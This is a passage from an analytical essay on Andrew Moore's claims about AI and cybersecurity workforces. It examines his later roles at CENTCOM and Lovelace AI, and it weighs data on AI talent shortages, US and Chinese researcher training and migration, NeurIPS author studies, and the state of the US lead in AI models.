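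Moore used a far larger number when he spoke. When Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, asked where things would stand in about ten years, Moore imagined a workforce in which "one person does the work of 10,000 people in 2022." Productivity would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year to get there in a decade, while a tenfold gain would take growth of about 26% a year. Horvitz had put the worldwide shortage of cybersecurity professionals at nearly three million, which 300 people could fill if each did the work of 10,000.

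The number was surely a figure of speech, but Moore said in the same answer that the United States would not need fewer "cyber warriors," that he hoped for a larger workforce, and that it would still take "quite an army of humans." These statements can all be true only if the amount of work grows at least as fast as productivity.

Moore did not explain why it would, but his other remarks suggest some reasons. He told the subcommittee that machines have to watch for known attacks because there are far too many for people to follow, but that people and AI systems also keep inventing new ones. Better detection also creates work. In an example from his written statement, an AI system identifies 27 new threats, and staff have to decide which to deal with first. A year later, in Defense One's *CENTCOM Hires AI Guru from Google* (2023), he said that when he worked on tools to catch money launderers,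 the launderers quickly matched every innovation.

This reasoning holds for contests, in which each side's improvement makes more work for the other. In work without an opponent, such as the Navy's inspections for rust, there may well be fewer jobs if one person can do the work of many.

### Why the emphasis changed

Moore never withdrew his 2016 argument, though he may have changed his mind about how much the country needed experts. The tools had improved, and Lohn, who had no commercial interest in cloud services, also told Rounds that AI was getting easier to learn. But Moore had already said in 2016 that existing workers would not need computer science degrees, and in 2022 he praised the recommendations of a commission that had asked for thousands of doctoral fellowships.

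The grants and fellowships Moore had recommended as a dean would have helped his university. He had since become a Google executive, and he now recommended the kind of cloud platforms the company sold. By April 2023, Google was one of four companies on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, according to DefenseScoop's *US Central Command recruits former Google Cloud leader and AI expert* (2023).

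Moore did tell the subcommittee that the department should build its systems "not on my cloud, necessarily, but on a secure cloud." In his written statement he also supported using several vendors and making it easy to move data between them, which he said would probably lower prices. This counts only slightly in his favour, because Google had a smaller cloud business than Amazon and Microsoft, and a smaller supplier gains when customers can divide their work or switch.

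The hearings also differed in subject and committee. Cruz's 2016 hearing was about AI in general, while Manchin's was about defending and attacking computer networks, and the Armed Services Committee does not write visa law. That is a good reason to leave immigration out of a written statement on cybersecurity, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the answer to Rounds, who had asked about engineers from China.

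Horvitz, who also worked for a company that sold cloud AI tools, answered the same question a few minutes later. He said he was proud that the country was "still the world's talent magnet," though he did not propose changing the visa system. So a witness with a similar job could mention foreign talent to the committee. Moore had also discussed it on The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2018). But one short answer at a hearing is weak evidence that Moore had stopped caring about it.

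The different subject probably explains most of the change, and his job probably explains much of the emphasis on cloud platforms. There is little evidence that he had come to think experts mattered less, but he seems to have decided that many more people could do useful work with AI without becoming experts.

### Central Command and Lovelace AI

Moore left Google in January 2023. On 19 April, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees American military operations in the Middle East and parts of Asia, announced that it had hired him as its first adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023), he would advise its leaders on applying these technologies to their missions and work with the task forces testing drones and AI.

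The appointment was a small example of the government's trouble finding technical staff. Schuyler Moore (no relation), the command's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that the command had wanted more technical people but had not advertised for an adviser of this kind, and that Andrew Moore "happened to reach out." She said the department did not necessarily have his sort of talent and had not invested in it in past decades.

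The command's announcement did not mention China, but the news site Al-Monitor (2023) presented the hire as part of an effort to keep a technological edge over the country. Defense One paraphrased Moore as saying that the Middle East was, "albeit indirectly," a site of technological competition between the United States and China. He also repeated his advice from the year before that the people using a tool should be able to fix it within hours, not wait three months for a vendor. He told Fox News that some countries, which he did not name, were becoming "scarily good" at using AI for illegal surveillance.

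He was much more direct at a Pentagon symposium in February 2024. "There are two application areas where they have outperformed hyperscalers in the United States," he said of China, as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google. This went further than "losing ground," because he was now saying that China was ahead in some uses of AI. But he refused to name the two areas, so outsiders could not check the claim.

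Moore ranked large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only fourth among his concerns about China, without identifying the first three. He said the American goal should be to "get good at using advanced technology" for automation in the armed forces, in intelligence agencies, and with Western allies. In the reported remarks, he did not attribute China's progress to its supply of engineers.

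Moore was still advising Central Command at the time of the symposium. A later Central Command release about the hiring of another official also listed him as an adviser, but the command does not appear to have announced when the role ended. He had already founded Lovelace AI, a Pittsburgh company that sells to defence and commercial customers, when he took the post, so he was urging the armed forces to adopt AI while building a business that could profit if they did.

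Lovelace AI (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had completed its first major round of investment, led by RRE Ventures. It presented its product publicly in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Startup Lovelace targets contextual AI engine at mission-critical use cases* (2026) explained that the software sits between an AI agent and a large store of data and picks out the records the agent needs for an investigation. Moore's remarks quoted in the article were about the product.

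Since 2022, Moore seems to have said little in public about how many AI experts the country needs, and apparently nothing about visas. He came closest in an interview with *Love Lace*, a publication of the Pittsburgh Technology Council, a local trade group, in which he praised the city's "really good talent" and its practical attitude. According to the article, he had about 20 engineers and scientists, after managing thousands earlier in his career, and saw this as proof that exceptional talent could outperform scale. This is the interviewer's paraphrase in a flattering profile, and the size of one start-up is not evidence of how many experts a country should train.

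Moore also does not appear to have discussed AI that writes code, which could change the value of his advice to learn Python. He did not comment when the subject came up at the 2022 hearing. Horvitz described Copilot, a Microsoft coding assistant then in limited release, and told Kelly that systems for writing code automatically were already "surprisingly real."

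## Whether the shortage and the loss of ground to China came about

Later data can test four claims in Moore's argument: that employers want more AI experts than the United States supplies, that China trains more of them, that the United States depends on foreign experts it could lose, and that the US lead in AI would shrink. One can be true without the others. For example, China could train more experts while the United States still had enough, and the United States could have fewer experts than China and still have the best models.

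### Demand for AI experts

Employers usually call it a shortage when they cannot fill a job at the salary they offer, but economists do not count every unfilled job as one. Some jobs go unfilled in any healthy labour market because hiring takes time, and higher pay normally attracts new workers or leads some employers to stop trying to hire. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron wrote in 1959 that a shortage arises when demand grows faster than supply can follow. The usual signs are rising pay and vacancies that become more numerous or stay open longer, but economists have not agreed on where a tight market becomes a shortage. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that studies pay and jobs, looks mainly at pay. "The footprint of a bona fide labor shortage is rising wages," according to its *U.S. labor shortage?*, which is about the labour market in general.

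Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, concluded that the shortage of AI workers was real. On the job site Indeed, AI postings more than doubled between 2015 and 2018, while searches for such jobs grew slowly. But they warned that nobody agreed on who counted as an AI expert. One company estimated that the world had 22,000 people with doctorates who could do AI research, while another estimated that it had over 700,000 people skilled in machine learning.

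The White House Council of Economic Advisers published the most thorough comparison of AI talent supply and demand, the *AI Talent Report*, in January 2025. The report classed 154 of 2,320 fields of study as relevant to AI software or hardware, then compared degrees in those fields with job postings. From 2015 to 2022, postings for AI software jobs grew by an average of 31.7% a year, while relevant bachelor's degrees grew by 8.2%, master's degrees by 8.5% and doctorates by 2.9%.

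CEA cautioned that the two measures are too different to compare in level, so the gap in growth does not show how many experts are missing. It also could not separate the postings by the degree required. Moore's AI experts had advanced training, but a posting could count because it mentioned "generative AI" or "robotics." The growth rate also looks unreliable. CEA reported elsewhere that listings requiring AI skills rose 257% between 2015 and 2023, or about 17% a year. Either postings fell sharply in 2023 or the two figures cover different jobs. Even so, 17% is twice the growth rate of bachelor's degrees.

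Demand has kept growing since. In August 2026 LinkedIn reported that American AI job postings had roughly doubled since 2023, and that the typical one listed about $177,000 in pay, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. Those pay figures don't show whether AI salaries have risen, but CEA cited a survey in which AI professionals' salaries rose by 10% to 13% between 2021 and 2022, when consumer prices rose by about 8%.

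Employers seem to want experience most of all. In the G7 countries, the share of cybersecurity postings that ask for AI skills doubled in a year to 28.5%, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Senior roles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%. These figures come from an industry consortium, but they are a bad sign for the people Moore advised in 2022 to take two courses and let an employer teach them the rest.

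Some hardware jobs are unfilled as well. Hale (2026), in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, reported that half of the advertised technician jobs had been open for over a month. A month is not very long for a skilled job to stay open, and few of these technicians would be AI experts in Moore's sense.

Claims of a shortage of scientists and engineers are decades old, and some scholars doubt them. In *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Ron Hira pointed out that Arrow and Capron complained in 1959 about "how little direct evidence" supported such claims. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum reached much the same view in 2014. Hira's main evidence is pay. According to *A STEM Workforce Debate*, in the same publication, he found that STEM wages had been largely stagnant for years, while employers relied on lower-paid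 contractors and guest workers.

Hira is persuasive about STEM as a whole, and his argument counts against the NSCAI's use of 430,000 open computer science jobs as evidence of an AI talent shortage. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about AI experts, who are a small part of the STEM workforce and whose pay is far from stagnant. Employers probably face a shortage of experienced AI specialists. There is little sign of a shortage among technical workers generally, and the data on junior hiring suggest that many beginners would struggle to find a job.

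### Graduates and top researchers

China trains far more scientists and engineers than the United States. In 2022, according to CEA, it awarded nearly six times as many bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, although its population was only 4.2 times as large. It awarded 65% more doctorates in these fields in 2018 and 99% more in 2022. In *America's human capital edge* (2023), a Brookings podcast interview, Zwetsloot said that China produced about 10,000 STEM doctorates a year in 2000 and the United States 20,000. He and his colleagues projected close to 80,000 for China in 2025 and a little under 40,000 for the United States. China was therefore very likely ahead by 2016, when Moore told the Senate that the United States was not winning in its rate of production.

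None of these figures is a count of AI experts. CEA could not apply its list of 154 fields to China, which publishes totals only for broad categories such as "science." When its economists applied the broad categories to American data, about a third of the graduates were in fields with no relevance to AI. The choice of definition also changes the ratio. In a *Washington Post* article, Damien Ma of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used 2020 figures of about 1.7 million Chinese bachelor's degrees and 500,000 American ones, a ratio of 3.4. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) summarises the article in Chinese.

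On quality, CEA estimated that American universities had trained 90% more of the top AI researchers with doctorates than Chinese universities had. It inferred this from leading researchers working in China, of whom 75.2% had Chinese doctorates and 10.7% had American ones. It assumed that 90.7% of people with Chinese doctorates and 6.7% of people with American doctorates end up working in China. Dividing 75.2 by 90.7 gives 0.83 for China, and dividing 10.7 by 6.7 gives 1.6 for the United States, about 1.9 times the Chinese figure.

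The method is clever, but its result depends heavily on the figure of 6.7% for American graduates who went to China. If the figure had been 10%, the American advantage would fall from 90% to about 30%. The estimate also describes researchers who were prominent in 2022, most of whom had trained years earlier.

The best evidence on where top researchers come from is a series of studies of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The think tank MacroPolo began the series with a sample of 675 researchers from the 2019 conference. Ma and Binyi Yang continued it in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference from first degree to current employer. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the researchers had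 reported their own careers on the conference's submission platform, and that Ma and Yang processed the data with AI tools and human checks. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports MacroPolo's earlier results.

| Conference | Working in the US | Working in China | First degree from China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
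| 2022, MacroPolo's figures | 42% | 28% | nearly half | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022, Carnegie's figures | 46% | 27% | 46% | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 57% | Carnegie Endowment |

Only 13% of the 2025 group earned their first degree in the United States. *The Economist*'s own count for the same conference found a slightly smaller Chinese share, 51%, 凤凰网 reported. Nine of the ten universities where the most authors had studied as undergraduates were Chinese.

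The studies have weaknesses. A conference with 25,677 authors is a loose measure of an elite. Companies that keep their best work secret hardly appear in it, though they do some of the strongest American research. MacroPolo's editions assigned researchers to the country where their employer had its headquarters, so someone in an American company's Beijing laboratory counted as American. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a rise from 11% to 41% in six years.

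### Who stays in the United States

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. Non-citizens earned 59% of the country's AI-relevant doctorates in 2022 but only 11% of the bachelor's degrees, according to CEA. If the United States keeps 89% of the researchers who took their first degrees there, as Ma and Yang found, the new Carnegie figures imply that this group makes up only about a third of the top researchers working in the country.

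Many of the others are Chinese. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma and Yang found that the share with Chinese first degrees rose by another four percentage points by 2025. Some companies may depend less on Chinese graduates. *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree.

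Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. Nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates there through 2018 remained for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who were at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

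A hundred people is a small sample, and all of them had chosen the United States before relations with China got much worse. A few departures can also matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon while Moore was dean there. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI model developers.

The larger change is among people who never come to the United States. Among researchers with first degrees from China, the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Ma and Yang attributed this to jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. In a survey that CEA cited, 60% of foreign AI PhDs in the United States reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. The rules may tighten again. According to Stan, the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas.

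Students who do come seem to have become less keen to stay. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a survey in which Chinese STEM students were about evenly split between staying and returning, and contrasts this with an 87% stay rate a decade earlier. The comparison is unfair because it sets students' plans against what earlier graduates did, and it covers all of STEM, not just AI.

The Hoover Institution studied researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in 2025. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reported the study's conclusion that visa curbs and export controls alone could no longer close the American talent gap. The study shows that China can build a strong laboratory largely from people it trained itself.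 Most of the DeepSeek researchers with American experience were now in China, but this is weak evidence of an exodus from the United States, because most of a Chinese company's staff can be expected to live in China.

The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. Ma and Yang put its net gain at 2,145 researchers and China's net loss at 1,729. These figures appear to cover whole careers, because 2,145 is roughly the number working in the United States minus the number who took first degrees there. They are therefore weak evidence of who moved in 2025. The ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to American-origin researchers in China fell from 46:1 in 2022 to 30:1 in 2025. China has tried to attract foreigners with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, but it is struggling to recruit them, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China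 struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

On this evidence, the loss Moore feared has come mainly from students who stay in China, so persuading experts already in America to remain would do little to reverse it.

### What is left of the AI lead

The United States now has fewer skilled people in AI than China. China has 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States 14,000, according to the research data company Digital Science. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported from the same source that China has more than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. China's lead is smaller towards the top of the field, with 1.2 times as many NeurIPS authors as the United States, compared with 3.6 times as many active researchers. Among a still more select group in 2022, CEA put 57% in the United States and 12% in China, though those figures are now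 four years old.

China has also caught up in published research. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of American institutions among the 25 most prolific in AI fell from 18 to 15, while the number of Chinese ones rose from two to six. Google ranked first in Carnegie's 2022 list of institutions, and Peking University ranked first in the 2025 list. Part of this shift may reflect what companies choose to publish.

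As of December 2026, the United States still has the strongest public models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Ma and Yang described a regular pattern in which an American laboratory releases a new model and a Chinese open-weight one soon follows.

The United States also has the advantage in computing power, with a "major edge" in access to the most advanced chips, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Government use of AI is much harder to judge. No public measure appears to compare the two countries, and Moore's 2024 remark that China was ahead in two applications doesn't help because he would not name them.

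Those who think the American lead is fragile worry that the country could lose the people who will build the next models. Sheehan and Zhuang called the American pool of research and engineering talent one of the country's strongest long-term advantages and said it was at risk. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, said that Chinese founders increasingly see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. The article also noted that reviewers had ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

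Others think that Americans exaggerate the threat. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argued that people who say slowing American development would let China win the race misread what China can do. His title refers to the Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians warned of in the late 1950s, which turned out not to exist. The two countries may also not be in the same race. Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed why the US and China had chosen different strategies in a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* If China cares more about putting AI to use than about having the best model, a lead of a few months in models may matter little.

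China now has more of the top researchers by Carnegie's count, but it does not have the best models. The record so far therefore weighs against the view that talent decides everything, which the NSCAI commissioners came close to saying. Chips and money are the obvious explanations. Another is delay, since a researcher who stayed in Beijing in 2023 may do their most important work in 2030. The present data fit either chips or delay. If chips explain the gap, the American lead could last as long as the advantage in chips does, but if delay explains it, the lead is already coming to an end.

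### AI systems doing engineers' work

All these counts rest on the assumption that building AI will keep requiring many experts. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, which gives some reason to doubt this. But the models that the research group Epoch AI tested that October fell far short of a training method people had recently devised.

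AI engineers spend much of their day writing code, but someone still has to decide what is worth trying and notice when a result is wrong. If AI takes over most of the coding, companies may need fewer engineers for each project and care more about the few with good judgment. That would fit the cybersecurity figures, in which senior jobs grew about eleven times as fast as junior ones. Moore's problem of experts training too few successors could also return, this time inside companies, because people usually acquire that judgment by doing junior work.
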